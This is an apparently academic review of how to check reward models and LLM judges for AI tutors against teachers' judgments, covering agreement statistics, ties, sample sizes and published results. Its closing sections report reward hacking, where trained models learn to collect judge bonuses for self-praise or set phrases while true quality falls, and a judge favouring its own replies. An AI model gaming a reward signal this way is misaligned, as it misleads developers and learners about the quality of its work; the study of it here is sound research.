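Experts may also agree more just because they have seen one another's judgments. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, describes the ratings in SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. The experts rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first scores during the second round. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some may have corrected mistakes, and others simply deferred to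 their colleagues.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently labelled why a student had gone wrong in each of 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. They chose from five causes, such as a conceptual gap or a slip in the working, or marked the excerpt as impossible to diagnose. They disagreed on 29 excerpts (kappa = 0.588), then settled these by returning to the transcripts and the written definitions, without seeing any language model's answers. This took about 90 minutes, or three minutes per disagreement.

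Three language models had kappas of 0.52 to 0.60 with the final labels, close to the agreement between the two researchers before their discussion. The models' kappas with one another were much higher, at 0.76 to 0.78, partly because all three tended to diagnose conceptual gaps where the researchers had not. If the researchers had seen the models' answers, they might have taken that consensus as evidence and moved their labels towards it.

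### Ties

Experts often disagree about whether either option is better, rather than about which one is. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of language model answers. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

Those figures exclude one of the six annotators, whom the researchers removed for agreeing less with the others. Removing an annotator for that reason raises agreement almost automatically, and it could exclude someone with an unusual but reasonable view of quality. An attention check set in advance is a better way to exclude careless teachers.

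The way developers count ties can greatly change a reward model's result. Suppose experts judge 200 pairs, declare 40 ties, and the reward model matches their choice on 128 of the other 160:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 128 / 160 | 80% |
| Count each as half a match | (128 + 20) / 200 | 74% |
| Count each as a mistake | 128 / 200 | 64% |

Leaving ties out is usually the clearest choice, provided the developer also reports how many there were. A reward model almost always scores one dialogue higher than the other, and if experts see no difference between the two, their judgment can't show that the model ranked them wrongly. Half credit makes more sense for win rates between tutors, where Chang and colleagues use it. The reward model's margins on tied pairs are still informative, because a good model should usually give those dialogues similar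 scores.

Some ties in published data reflect disagreement or inconsistency rather than a judgement that two options are equal. *DeepTutor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a personalised tutoring system, recorded a tie whenever its two annotators gave different verdicts. *PATS* recorded a tie when an LLM judge's verdict changed with the order of the options. It is best to record splits between teachers, inconsistent verdicts from a judge and equally good dialogues separately.

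### How precise the agreement rate is

A reward model's agreement on a sample of pairs will differ somewhat from its agreement on all the pairs the developer could have sampled. A 95% interval gives a range of plausible values. Developers who repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time would find that about 95% of the intervals contained the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for percentages, including those near 100%:

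(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed agreement, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96. For PEARL's two checks, one on high-margin pairs and one on a random sample, it gives:

| Pairs | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First check, high-margin only | 90 of 100 | 83 to 94% |
| Later check, all pairs | 246 of 300 | 77 to 86% |
| Later check, low-margin | 52 of 75 | 58 to 79% |
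| Later check, medium-margin | 78 of 102 | 67 to 84% |
| Later check, high-margin | 116 of 123 | 89 to 97% |

The interval is widest for low-margin pairs, which matter most in training. PEARL's true agreement with the experts on these pairs could be anywhere from not much better than guessing to almost 80%.

Small samples can also create apparent differences between people and models. In *PATS*, the win rate for proactivity was 75% with teachers judging and 45% to 65% with LLM judges, but this gap may be due to the small sample. With only 20 pairs, the interval around 75% runs from 53% to 89%.

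To plan a check, developers can use a simpler formula for the number of pairs:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the margin of error they want. If they expect 80% agreement, they need about 246 pairs for a margin of 5 percentage points and 683 for a margin of 3. In the blind comparison of human and AI tutors, annotators needed 45 to 60 minutes for 30 pairs of shortened dialogues. At that speed, two teachers judging 246 pairs would need roughly 12 to 16 hours between them, and 683 pairs would take 34 to 46 hours. Full-length dialogues would take longer.

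A weighted sample needs a different margin-of-error calculation because some labels count more than others. In the earlier example, 100 labels from each margin group gave weighted agreement of 73.9%, with a margin of error of about 6.0 points. The recommended division of the same 300 labels, roughly 195 low-margin, 90 medium-margin and 15 high-margin pairs, reduces the margin of error to about 4.8 points.

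#### Pairs that share a problem or a teacher

These formulas assume that each pair provides independent evidence, but pairs based on the same problem may be easy or hard for the same reason. If a reward model misunderstands one fractions problem, it may rank several of its dialogues wrongly. A common correction is

effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of pairs per problem and ρ is the correlation between results on the same problem. Petukhova and Kochmar's 337 labelled pairs came from 25 tutoring dialogues, or about 13 pairs each. If the correlation were 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 150 independent pairs. At 74% agreement, the margin of error would then be 7.0 points instead of 4.7.

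When the correlation is unknown, developers can use a bootstrap. They draw problems at random with replacement, keep all of each problem's pairs, and calculate agreement for the new sample. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Narayanan resampled news articles this way because each had 16 summaries.

The best way to avoid this is to use many problems with one pair each. When that isn't possible, developers can at least limit how often each dialogue appears. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* arranged the six answers to each question in a circle and compared each answer only with its two neighbours, which made six pairs per question instead of the possible 15.

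Only two teachers labelled PEARL's 300 pairs, so the interval of 77% to 86% describes how the reward model might do on other pairs with those same teachers. Two other teachers with different views of good tutoring could give a result outside that interval. Having the same two teachers label more pairs wouldn't show how much the result depends on them.

The choice of raters can greatly affect the measured agreement. SummEval also has ratings by five crowdworkers, and Narayanan compared an LLM judge's scores with both groups' ratings. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings varied with the news article and barely with which system had written the summary. The two groups followed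 different rating procedures, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

Correcting for noise would not have revealed the problem, because both groups were consistent. It helps to include some pairs that compare a good tutor with a clearly poor one. If the teachers' labels don't distinguish the two, high agreement between teachers isn't reassuring.

### Comparing two reward models

PEARL's reward model agreed with the teachers on 246 of 300 random pairs, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them on 235. The confidence intervals for these agreement rates, 77% to 86% and 73% to 83%, overlap considerably, but they were calculated separately and so don't account for both models having judged the same pairs.

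McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one model agrees with the experts. Let b be the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The difference is significant at the 5% level if

(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84

For PEARL and GPT-5.1, b − c is 246 − 235 = 11, so the numerator is 121. The result is significant only if the two models differ on 31 pairs or fewer, for example if only PEARL's model is right on 21 and only GPT-5.1 is right on 10. An exact version of the test, which is safer with such small numbers, lowers the limit to 25 pairs.

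Chang and colleagues don't report how many pairs the two models differed on, but the totals suggest it was probably more than 31. PEARL's model disagreed with the teachers on 54 pairs and GPT-5.1 on 65. For the models to differ on only 31 pairs, they would have to share 44 of those mistakes, or 81% of the mistakes PEARL's model made. If they shared half of the mistakes PEARL's model made, they would differ on 65 pairs, and a lead of 11 or more in either direction would arise by chance about 17% of the time. PEARL's model may be slightly better at predicting these teachers' choices, but the published figures aren't enough to establish that.

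Petukhova and Kochmar used McNemar's test to check whether adding synthetic examples to a small scorer's training data improved its agreement with people. Agreement rose from 68% to 74%, with a p-value of 0.018. The p-value probably overstates the evidence. The researchers had expanded their 337 labelled pairs to 414 by inference, so if people preferred reply A to B and B to C, the researchers added a pair in which A beat C. The added pairs contain no new human judgments, but the test counts them as if they did. The researchers had also tried several combinations of training data and highlighted the best ones, which makes a lucky result more likely.

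### Simple rules as baselines

A reward model should be compared, on the same pairs, with rules that require no understanding of teaching, such as choosing the longer dialogue, the one with more question marks, or the one in which the tutor writes less. These comparisons take almost no extra work because the expert labels already exist. Chang and colleagues compared PEARL's reward model with other models but not with any such rule.

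Suppose that experts choose the longer dialogue in 204 of 300 pairs. A rule that always picks the longer one would score 68%, much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model with 82% agreement would seem clearly superior, but it may still rely heavily on length:

| Experts' choice | Pairs | Reward model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Longer dialogue | 204 | 194 (95%) |
| Shorter dialogue | 96 | 52 (54%) |
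| All | 300 | 246 (82%) |

When the experts prefer the shorter dialogue, this reward model is little better than chance at predicting their choice. The second row shows this weakness, which is not visible in the total.

A reward model may also favour tutor messages just because they contain questions. In an example from *EduFair-Bench*, a tutor in a chemistry dialogue asked the student to recall a reason and then gave the answer in the same message. The LLM judge credited the tutor with guiding the student and leaving them something to do, apparently because the message contained a question. The human labeller gave credit for neither. To test for this fault, developers can look at pairs where experts rejected the dialogue with more questions and check how often the reward model chose it.

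A correlation with length doesn't prove that a judge relies on length alone. Narayanan found that the LLM judge's scores were related to summary length, but the judge still separated the summarisation systems nearly as well after a statistical adjustment for length. Good tutoring dialogues may also need to be longer, so the most useful cases are those where the experts preferred the shorter dialogue.

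### Why similar win rates are not pairwise agreement

Researchers sometimes report a correlation between human and automatic win rates as evidence that a judge agrees with people. Zhao and colleagues did this for DeepTutor, which adapts its explanations and practice questions to a record of what the learner knows. Ten university students, rather than teachers, compared it with a simple tutor in 45 sessions, nine from each of five subject areas. Two students judged each session on ten qualities, such as personalisation and logical depth, without knowing which system was which. An LLM judge compared the two systems on the same sessions and qualities.

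For each quality, the researchers calculated how often the students preferred DeepTutor and how often the LLM judge did. These win rates had a correlation of 0.82 across the ten qualities, which suggests that DeepTutor's relative strengths were similar in the students' and the judge's ratings. With only ten points, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.39 to 0.96. Even this interval assumes that the qualities are independent, although the same students rated all ten in the same sessions.

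The correlation doesn't show whether the judge and the students made the same choice in any particular session. Suppose both prefer DeepTutor in 36 of 45 sessions (80%) on one quality and in 27 (60%) on another, with no ties, so their win rates are identical. On the first quality, the nine sessions in which the students reject DeepTutor could all be different from the nine in which the judge does. They would then disagree in 18 sessions, for 60% agreement. On the second, agreement could be as low as 20%. Adding 10 points to all of the judge's win rates would also leave the correlation unchanged.

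Zhao and colleagues had human and LLM preferences for the same 450 combinations of session and quality, so they could have measured agreement directly by counting how many matched.

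## How published tutoring reward models have fared

Three research teams have tested the same tutoring reward model on pairs of replies, and their results differ widely. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained the small model to score a tutor's next reply as part of *MathTutorBench*, a benchmark for AI mathematics tutors. It scored an expert teacher's reply higher than a novice's in 84% of pairs. On Petukhova and Kochmar's test pairs, it agreed with the human choice 69% of the time. On PEARL's 300 pairs, it agreed with experienced teachers 50.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

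All three figures can be right, because the tests have little in common beyond mathematics tutoring:

| Test | What a pair contains | Source of the label | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macina and colleagues | A novice's reply and an expert's rewrite of it | The rewrite counts as better | 482 | 84% |
| Petukhova and Kochmar | Two replies to the same mistake, mostly close in quality | Four people with degrees in computer science or language processing | 414 | 69% |
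| Chang and colleagues | Two whole dialogues on the same problem | Two experienced teachers | 300 | 50.7% |

### How the model learned to score replies

Macina and colleagues had few direct comparisons between tutor replies, so they inferred which reply was better from existing labels. MRBench, which Petukhova and Kochmar also used, has labels for qualities such as giving guidance. They chose the reply with more of the desired qualities as the winner and formed no pair when the counts were equal. MathDial's human tutoring dialogues have labels for the purpose of each teacher turn, so a reply that probed the student's understanding could beat one that gave away part of the solution.

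The team fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on these pairs. Training on MathDial alone gave 77% agreement on the expert–novice test, MRBench alone gave 80%, and the two together gave 84%. The team also tried requiring a wider score gap when one reply had many more desired qualities than the other, but agreement for the model trained on MRBench alone went from 80% to 79%.

Another attempt used 22,000 synthetic pairs, made from school mathematics problems with a guiding question for each step of the solution. A model trained on those pairs alone reached only 60%, little better than one with no fine-tuning. Training on them mostly teaches a model to prefer questions over solution steps, which evidently isn't enough to tell an expert's reply from a novice's.

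Macina and colleagues chose the final version because it did best on the 482 test pairs, so the pairs were not strictly held out. They had only a handful of versions to choose from, so this probably raised the 84% only slightly.

### Expert rewrites against novice replies

The test pairs came from Bridge, a collection of 700 excerpts from real online tutoring by novices. For each excerpt, an expert teacher identified the kind of mistake the student had made, chose a strategy and a purpose for the reply, and then rewrote the novice's reply. The labels rest on the assumption that the rewrite is better. This is reasonable for most pairs, but it doesn't show which reply a teacher would prefer without knowing who wrote each one.

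The replies in these pairs often differ widely. Macina and colleagues describe novices who correct a mistake by stating the right answer, while experts give a hint or ask the student to explain. Petukhova and Kochmar add that many novice replies are stock phrases such as "try again", and suspect that the test overestimates the model's performance. To check, they tested the MathTutorBench model and their own on 181 pairs they assembled from Bridge. Both models scored 83%, but theirs was 5 points ahead on the harder pairs.

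Yet the expert–novice pairs were difficult for other scorers. General-purpose reward models, trained on people's preferences among ordinary chatbot replies, did only slightly better than chance. LLM judges, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, stayed below 70% even with detailed teaching guidelines in the prompt. A likely reason is that chatbot users usually want a direct, correct answer. By that standard, a novice who replies "It's 11/12" to the student who wrote 2/3 + 1/4 = 3/7 looks helpful. Whether a pair is easy therefore depends partly on the scorer's training, and a general reward model can misjudge a pair that almost any teacher would find obvious.

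### Two decent replies to the same mistake

MRBench has eight or nine replies to each student mistake, most of them written by language models. Most of the pairs that Petukhova and Kochmar gave their annotators were close in quality.

In one of MRBench's dialogues, for example, the student needs the name of a five-sided shape. A reply by the language model Claude Sonnet prompts the student to recall the prefix for five. An expert's reply is warmer but gives away part of the answer. Each reply lacks one desired quality, so they tie if every quality counts equally, as it did when Macina and colleagues built their training pairs. A tie produces no training pair, so the MathTutorBench model was not directly trained to weigh a better prompt against a kinder tone. The example also shows that an expert's reply isn't always clearly better.

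The fall from 84% to 69% is therefore expected with closer pairs. Even 69% may be too high, because the MathTutorBench model was trained on MRBench and may already have seen some of the replies in the test.

#### A smaller model with contrasting pairs

Petukhova and Kochmar wanted a reward model that handled such choices better. They trained a language model with only half a billion parameters on two kinds of pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

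For the first kind, they ranked MRBench replies by the weighted totals described earlier. This gave 2,979 training pairs from conversations outside the human test.

The other kind of pair was synthetic. Claude Sonnet 4 took a reply and changed one quality at a time, such as how clearly it pointed out the mistake. In the fractions example, "Have another look at your answer" might become "Have another look at how you got the 7 in 3/7", and the revision would be the winner. Claude improved weak replies in four ways and damaged good ones in five. It also produced some versions that improved everything at once and others with factual errors. There were 52,540 comparisons with factually wrong or otherwise poor replies, so the researchers kept a random 854 to stop these easy cases from dominating. That left 11,346 synthetic pairs. Two people each checked about 126 of them and agreed with the intended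 winner in 97% and 92% of cases.

The researchers trained three base models on different mixtures, with these results on the human test:

| Training pairs | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rankings | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| All synthetic pairs | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Rankings and all synthetic pairs | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Rankings and pairs that better address the misconception | 74% | 69% | 68% |
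| Rankings and pairs that better point out the mistake | 74% | 70% | 70% |

The MathTutorBench model got 69% on the same pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters, got 64%. RewardAnything, another 8-billion-parameter model, got 68% when its prompt included a short description of good tutoring.

There are some signs that the contrasting pairs helped the small model. The version trained on rankings alone occasionally gave the higher score to a reply that restated the problem or revealed the final answer, while the best version more often gave it to the reply that took the student through the reasoning. The mistakes of the small models trained on rankings alone and on synthetic pairs alone overlapped by only about 30%, so the two kinds of data may complement each other.

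Still, 74% is probably too high. Thirteen of the 15 results in the table lie between 67% and 70%. The two exceptions share a base model and most of their training data, and neither of the larger models showed a similar improvement. Choosing the best mixtures by their results on the test itself also favours lucky ones, so the lead over the outside models would probably shrink on newly labelled pairs.

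Disagreement among the annotators doesn't explain the remaining errors. Their Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 corresponds to about 86% raw agreement if choices were evenly split with no ties. A perfect model could then match a single annotator on about 92% of pairs, by the earlier formula for independent errors. Even if that ceiling is several points too high, a model at 74% has plenty of room to improve.

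### From single replies to whole dialogues

Chang and colleagues tested the MathTutorBench model and several other scorers on the 300 random pairs for which their own reward model reached 82.0%:

| Scorer | All pairs | High margin | Medium margin | Low margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78.3% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.0% | 89.4% | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0% | 89.4% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
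| MathTutorBench reward model | 50.7% | 50.4% | 54.9% | 45.3% |
| InnoSpark reward model | 46.0% | 50.4% | 45.1% | 40.0% |

The MathTutorBench model stayed at chance even on high-margin pairs, where one dialogue was much better than the other. A scorer that measured quality imprecisely would make fewer mistakes as the gap widened, as all three general language models did. The MathTutorBench model's scores seem to have been almost unrelated to what separated these dialogues.

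Chang and colleagues don't explain how they applied a scorer of single replies to a conversation, and each obvious method has a problem:

- **Scoring the tutor's last turn** could penalise success. A good dialogue about the fractions might end with "Yes, 11/12, and you found the common denominator yourself." That turn contains the answer, and the model's training taught it to mark down replies that contain parts of the solution. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* reports this fault in its own LLM judge, which gave low scores to turns that confirmed a student's correct answer.
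- **Averaging over the tutor's turns** would ignore their order, and could favour a tutor that asks good questions but never brings the problem to an end. PEARL's teachers could see whether the dialogue had reached a conclusion.
- **Treating the whole transcript as one long reply** would give the model a text unlike those it trained on. None of the conversations in MathTutorBench has more than ten turns, while Chang and colleagues allowed up to 20.

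The 50.7% is good evidence against using this model to score whole dialogues, at least in the way Chang and colleagues did. It is little evidence about how well the model scores single replies, which is what the developers of EDUARDO used it for. PEARL's reward model also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on complete dialogues with simulated students. Testing PEARL's model on the single replies from Bridge or MRBench would show whether its ability carries over any better from whole dialogues to single replies.

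The InnoSpark reward model comes from a Chinese tutoring project. According to Chang and colleagues, its developers trained their tutor for qualities such as helpfulness, personalisation and creativity. The reward model's score of 46.0% is below the 50% expected by chance, but the 95% interval runs from 40% to 52%, so it may not have favoured worse teaching. Its size probably doesn't explain the low score, because it has 32 billion parameters, the same as PEARL's. A mismatch between its criteria and the teachers' is a more plausible explanation, although the figures can't confirm it.

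#### General language models on the same pairs

Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, did better than both of the outside tutoring reward models. Training a scorer on tutoring data therefore doesn't guarantee that it will beat a good general model, especially if the data have a different form from the test. Newer general models may well do better still.

Qwen3-235B is weak on low-margin pairs, which its overall score doesn't show. It equalled Gemini-3-Flash on high-margin pairs, at 89.4%, but matched the teachers on only 42 of the 75 low-margin pairs. The 95% interval for those is 45% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. This matters for training because most comparisons during reinforcement learning are likely to be close. With the illustrative mix used earlier, of 60% low-margin, 30% medium and 10% high, GPT-5.1 would agree with teachers on about 71%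 of pairs and Qwen3-235B on about 62%. That 9-point gap is wider than the 5-point gap between their overall figures, 78.3% and 73.0%. A developer relying on the overall figures might pick Qwen3-235B because it is cheaper and lose more agreement with teachers than expected.

### LLM judges on single replies

*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* reports very high agreement for an LLM judge of tutor replies. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rated from 1 to 5 how well a tutor's turn supported the student's own thinking. In a check on 550 pairs of replies, it rated the better reply higher in 516 pairs, the same in 32 and lower in two. Agreement was 93.8% with ties counted as mistakes and 99.6% with ties left out.

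These pairs came from the public training data for the MathTutorBench reward model, so the winners are mostly replies that ask, probe or guide, and many of the losers give away part of the solution. GPT-5-mini's rubric drew on the same ideas, including the criteria of MathTutorBench and MathDial, and rewarded guiding questions and penalised revealed answers. The result shows that GPT-5-mini can reliably apply a definition of good tutoring to replies that other researchers had sorted by a similar definition, but not that experienced teachers would make the same choices when two replies are close.

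GPT-5-mini's 93.8% also isn't directly comparable to the MathTutorBench model's 84% because, as the researchers note, the two tests used different data. Running GPT-5-mini on the 482 expert–novice pairs, or on Petukhova and Kochmar's, would give a fairer comparison.

#### A general judge and a specialised one

*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (June 2026) tested two automatic judges against human annotators on pairs of replies. The judges were GPT-5 and LoMTL, a specialised scorer of about 2 billion parameters that two of the study's three authors had helped develop. The annotators were ten students and professors of language processing, not teachers, and they made 105 comparisons in total.

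Each automatic judge rated whether a reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and left the student with a clear next step. A "yes" earned 1 point, "to some extent" half a point and "no" nothing. GPT-5 first checked the facts for both judges, and any reply with a factual error got zero. The reply with the higher total counted as the judge's choice.

The average kappa between the judge's choices and a person's was 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.52 for LoMTL. LoMTL agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.55). With evenly split choices and no ties, the judges' kappas would correspond to about 72% and 76% raw agreement. The sample is so small that the difference between the two judges could easily be due to chance.

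GPT-5 rated 76% of its own replies as giving the student a clear next step, while LoMTL rated only 20% of them that way. The researchers read the replies and found that GPT-5 often gave the full solution, which leaves the student nothing to do. GPT-5 also usually ranked its own reply above that of the study's best open model, but the human annotators preferred the open model's reply in 54.3% of comparisons. The rest were ties or went to GPT-5. When the annotators rejected GPT-5's reply, the most common reasons were that it revealed the final answer and gave the student less help with reasoning.

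Developers often use one model both to write sample dialogues and to judge them. Here, that would have made a typical fault of the tutor, giving away the answer, look like a strength.

### When the best systems get nearly the same score

A judge that can tell good teaching from bad may still be unable to rank the good examples. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which AI systems made teaching videos for a specified learner. The videos are prepared lessons, not dialogues, but the judging problem is similar. In the preliminary round, 77 teams submitted 1,612 videos. An LLM judge using Gemini-3-Flash scored each video from 1 to 5 on accuracy, teaching logic, fit to the learner and engagement.

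The ten systems with the highest average scores went on to a blind comparison by 59 raters, who were recruited from Prolific and were not teachers. The raters made 246 comparisons, each time seeing the description of the learner and choosing the video they thought would help that learner more.

The judge's ranking of the ten systems had a correlation of −0.17 with the crowd's, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The judge ranked the crowd's favourite system, tsunumon, fourth. The judge's top two systems finished eighth and tenth with the crowd.

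The ten systems' average scores ranged only from 4.47 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge gave similar scores when Lin and colleagues ran it again, so its ranking was repeatable. But the small differences it measured were not the ones that mattered to the raters. Some criteria hardly separated the videos. For instance, the judge recorded whether a lesson relied purely on calculation for 99.7% of the ten systems' videos, and it almost always decided in the video's favour. The raters' written reasons most often mentioned the visuals, how much of the topic the video covered and the examples it used.

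The judge may still be useful despite the correlation of −0.17. With only ten systems, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is possible. The ten were also selected for their high scores from the judge, which removed weak systems it might have ranked correctly. Keeping only high-scoring systems lowers agreement, whereas PEARL's first check raised it by keeping only pairs with wide margins.

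There is little expert evidence. A panel of ten teachers, school principals and professors ranked only the crowd's top three. Like the crowd, they put tsunumon first, but they reversed the order of the other two. Their agreement with one another was moderate.

Even the judge's low scores need careful interpretation. As a baseline, Lin and colleagues entered a program that retrieved existing human-made videos. The judge gave it 2.12 for accuracy, against an average of 4.31 for the submitted systems, mostly because the videos missed parts of the requested topic. Yet raters preferred its videos to those of the system the crowd ranked second in six of nine comparisons, and to those of the system ranked fifth in eight of nine. Nine comparisons with each system is a very small sample, but the judge put more weight on covering every requested point than these raters did.

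Bunched scores would be a particular problem in reinforcement learning, because GRPO magnifies small score differences within a group. A developer can check for bunching before asking any teachers for their preferences, by plotting the scores of dialogues from the current tutor.

### Credit for the form of a question

The LLM judge in *EduFair-Bench*, gpt-oss-120b, gave a chemistry tutor credit for guidance and a clear next step when the tutor had answered its own question. This went against the judge's instructions, under which a question earns no credit for guidance if the tutor answers it in the same turn, and a turn fails on the next step if the student only has to agree or repeat. A clearer rubric therefore may not fix the problem. The researchers ran the judge with little reasoning before its verdict, and a judge that first worked out what the student still had to do might get such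 cases right.

One dialogue can't show how common the mistake is. But *EduFair-Bench* also checked the judge against three human annotators on 180 tutor turns, and agreement was lowest on guidance and next steps, at 0.79 for each. It was 0.87 for answer leakage, 0.94 for recognising mistakes and 1.00 for tone. The annotators, all researchers in AI for education, also agreed with one another least on guidance and next steps. People seem to find these two qualities harder to judge too, so the judge's preference for questions probably explains only part of the gap.

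LoMTL has a related weakness. It found a clear next step in 92% of the factually correct replies from SocraticLM, a tutor trained to teach by questioning, while GPT-5 found one in 65% of the same replies. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* reports that SocraticLM often asked general questions about the problem that were unrelated to the student's mistake. A question such as "What is the problem asking you to find?" gives a student something to do but won't help one who has added the denominators.

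The MathTutorBench reward model may share this weakness. Macina and colleagues used it to compare language models' replies with those of human teachers. It scored the replies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, above the teachers' in 64% of cases, the same rate as for LearnLM-1.5-Pro, Google's specialised tutoring model. On a separate task, each model was given a dialogue containing a student's wrong solution and had to solve the problem itself. LearnLM-1.5-Pro got 74% right and Llama-3.2-3B got 13%. The equal rates aren't necessarily wrong, because a tutor can give a useful hint without having solved the whole problem. But a tutor that usually gets the wrong answer will sometimes ask a question that leads the student to that answer, and a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters may not detect this.

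## Checking again after the tutor has been trained on the score

A reward model can pass a check before the tutor is trained on its score and fail the same check afterwards, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Suppose it fails to detect badly aimed questions. This does limited harm in a benchmark, but in reinforcement learning the tutor is rewarded for each of those questions, so it asks more of them. The tutor's dialogues gradually stop resembling the ones that experts checked.

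### Why the first result expires

*EduFair-Bench* found a judge giving a tutor credit for a question that the tutor answered itself in the same message. Suppose a reward model has this fault, 6 of the 300 pairs in the original check contain such a dialogue, and the model agrees with teachers on one of those six and on 84% of the others. It then agrees on 248 pairs, or 83%, and nobody is likely to notice that five of the 52 disagreements have the same cause. If training makes the tutor answer its own questions so often that 150 of 300 pairs are affected, the same reward model agrees with teachers on about 151 pairs, or 50%.

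Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an LLM judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is credit that the judge consistently gives for something other than quality, such as length or self-praise. Noise varies by chance from one dialogue to the next. The main danger in training is a bias that favors some dialogues over others, because the tutor can learn to produce the favored ones.

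In these terms, overoptimisation means that the average bias keeps rising while the average true quality stalls or falls. Here is a made-up example:

| Training step | True quality | Bias | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| 200 | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| 400 | 66 | 24 | 90 |

The tutor improves up to step 200, though by less than the score indicates. After that the tutor gets worse while the score climbs almost as fast as before, so a developer who saw only the last column would keep training.

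Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their measure of true quality rose and then declined as training continued.

In practice, developers see only the sum of true quality and bias, so the two are hard to separate. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an LLM judge's rubric scores for either instruction-following or health questions. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of the response itself or a fixed format. The researchers could then track the score with and without the bonus.

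In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and sooner when the feature had already tended to appear in good responses, probably because training was reinforcing the two together. On a health benchmark, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

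If a judge overrates question marks, a tutor would probably learn to exploit that early in training, because good tutors ask many questions. A bias towards something rare in good tutoring might not show up until much later, after the developer has stopped checking.

### The trained PEARL tutor on three yardsticks

Chang and colleagues compared their finished tutor with five others in three ways. PEARL's own reward model scored the dialogues, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored them, and experienced teachers chose between pairs without knowing which tutor was which. The two middle columns show how many points the PEARL tutor was ahead or behind:

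| Other tutor | PEARL's reward model | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Teachers preferred PEARL / the other tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (PEARL's base model) | +13.3 | +15.1 | 64.1% / 31.2% |
| MuduoLLM-14B | +33.7 | +31.5 | 77.7% / 18.7% |
| InnoSpark-plus-72B | +41.0 | +37.1 | 81.5% / 14.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | +1.1 | −1.5 | 38.3% / 52.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −1.0 | −6.2 | 38.1% / 55.8% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The PEARL tutor ranked above its base model and the two specialised tutors, and below Gemini-3-Flash, on all three measures. Its win rate against its base model was 66.5%, counting ties as half a win.

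The rankings differ only on GPT-5.1, which the teachers and Gemini-3.1-Pro placed above PEARL's tutor. PEARL's reward model scored its own tutor at 92.9 and GPT-5.1 at 91.8, while Gemini scored them at 84.2 and 85.7. Gaps of 1.1 and 1.5 points are too small to rank two strong tutors, especially as Chang and colleagues give no margins of error. The teachers' preference is stronger evidence, although the number of comparisons isn't published. If the percentages are simple shares of pairs, there must have been at least 368 comparisons. With 368, GPT-5.1 would have won 193 of the 334 that had a winner. If the tutors were equally good, a lead that large for either one would occur in only about one in 200 studies.

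The averages are close, but the two automatic judges disagree much more on individual dimensions. On accuracy, PEARL's reward model put the PEARL tutor 0.6 points ahead of GPT-5.1, while Gemini-3.1-Pro put it 5.5 behind. On adaptivity, GPT-5.1 led by 1.3 points under the first judge and 16.5 under the second. But on control of answer leakage, the PEARL tutor led by 4.4 points under the first judge and 24.9 under the second. Across the other seven dimensions, Gemini-3.1-Pro put GPT-5.1 ahead by an average of 5.3 points. If the teachers minded leakage less than the equal weighting implies, that alone could explain their choice, though the published results don't show whether they did.

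Some evidence points against overoptimisation. The PEARL tutor's gain over its base model was slightly larger under Gemini-3.1-Pro than under its own reward model. If training had mostly taught the tutor to exploit a bias peculiar to the reward model, we would expect the opposite. The evidence would be stronger with a judge from outside the Gemini family, which also supplied the reward model's training labels. Still, the teachers preferred the trained tutor to its base model by about two to one.

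The gains on two dimensions look less reliable. Accuracy rose by 6.1 points when scored by PEARL's reward model but by 2.9 when scored by Gemini-3.1-Pro, and Socratic guidance rose by 9.5 and 4.2 points respectively. About half of each gain measured by the reward model may therefore be specific to that model's scoring.

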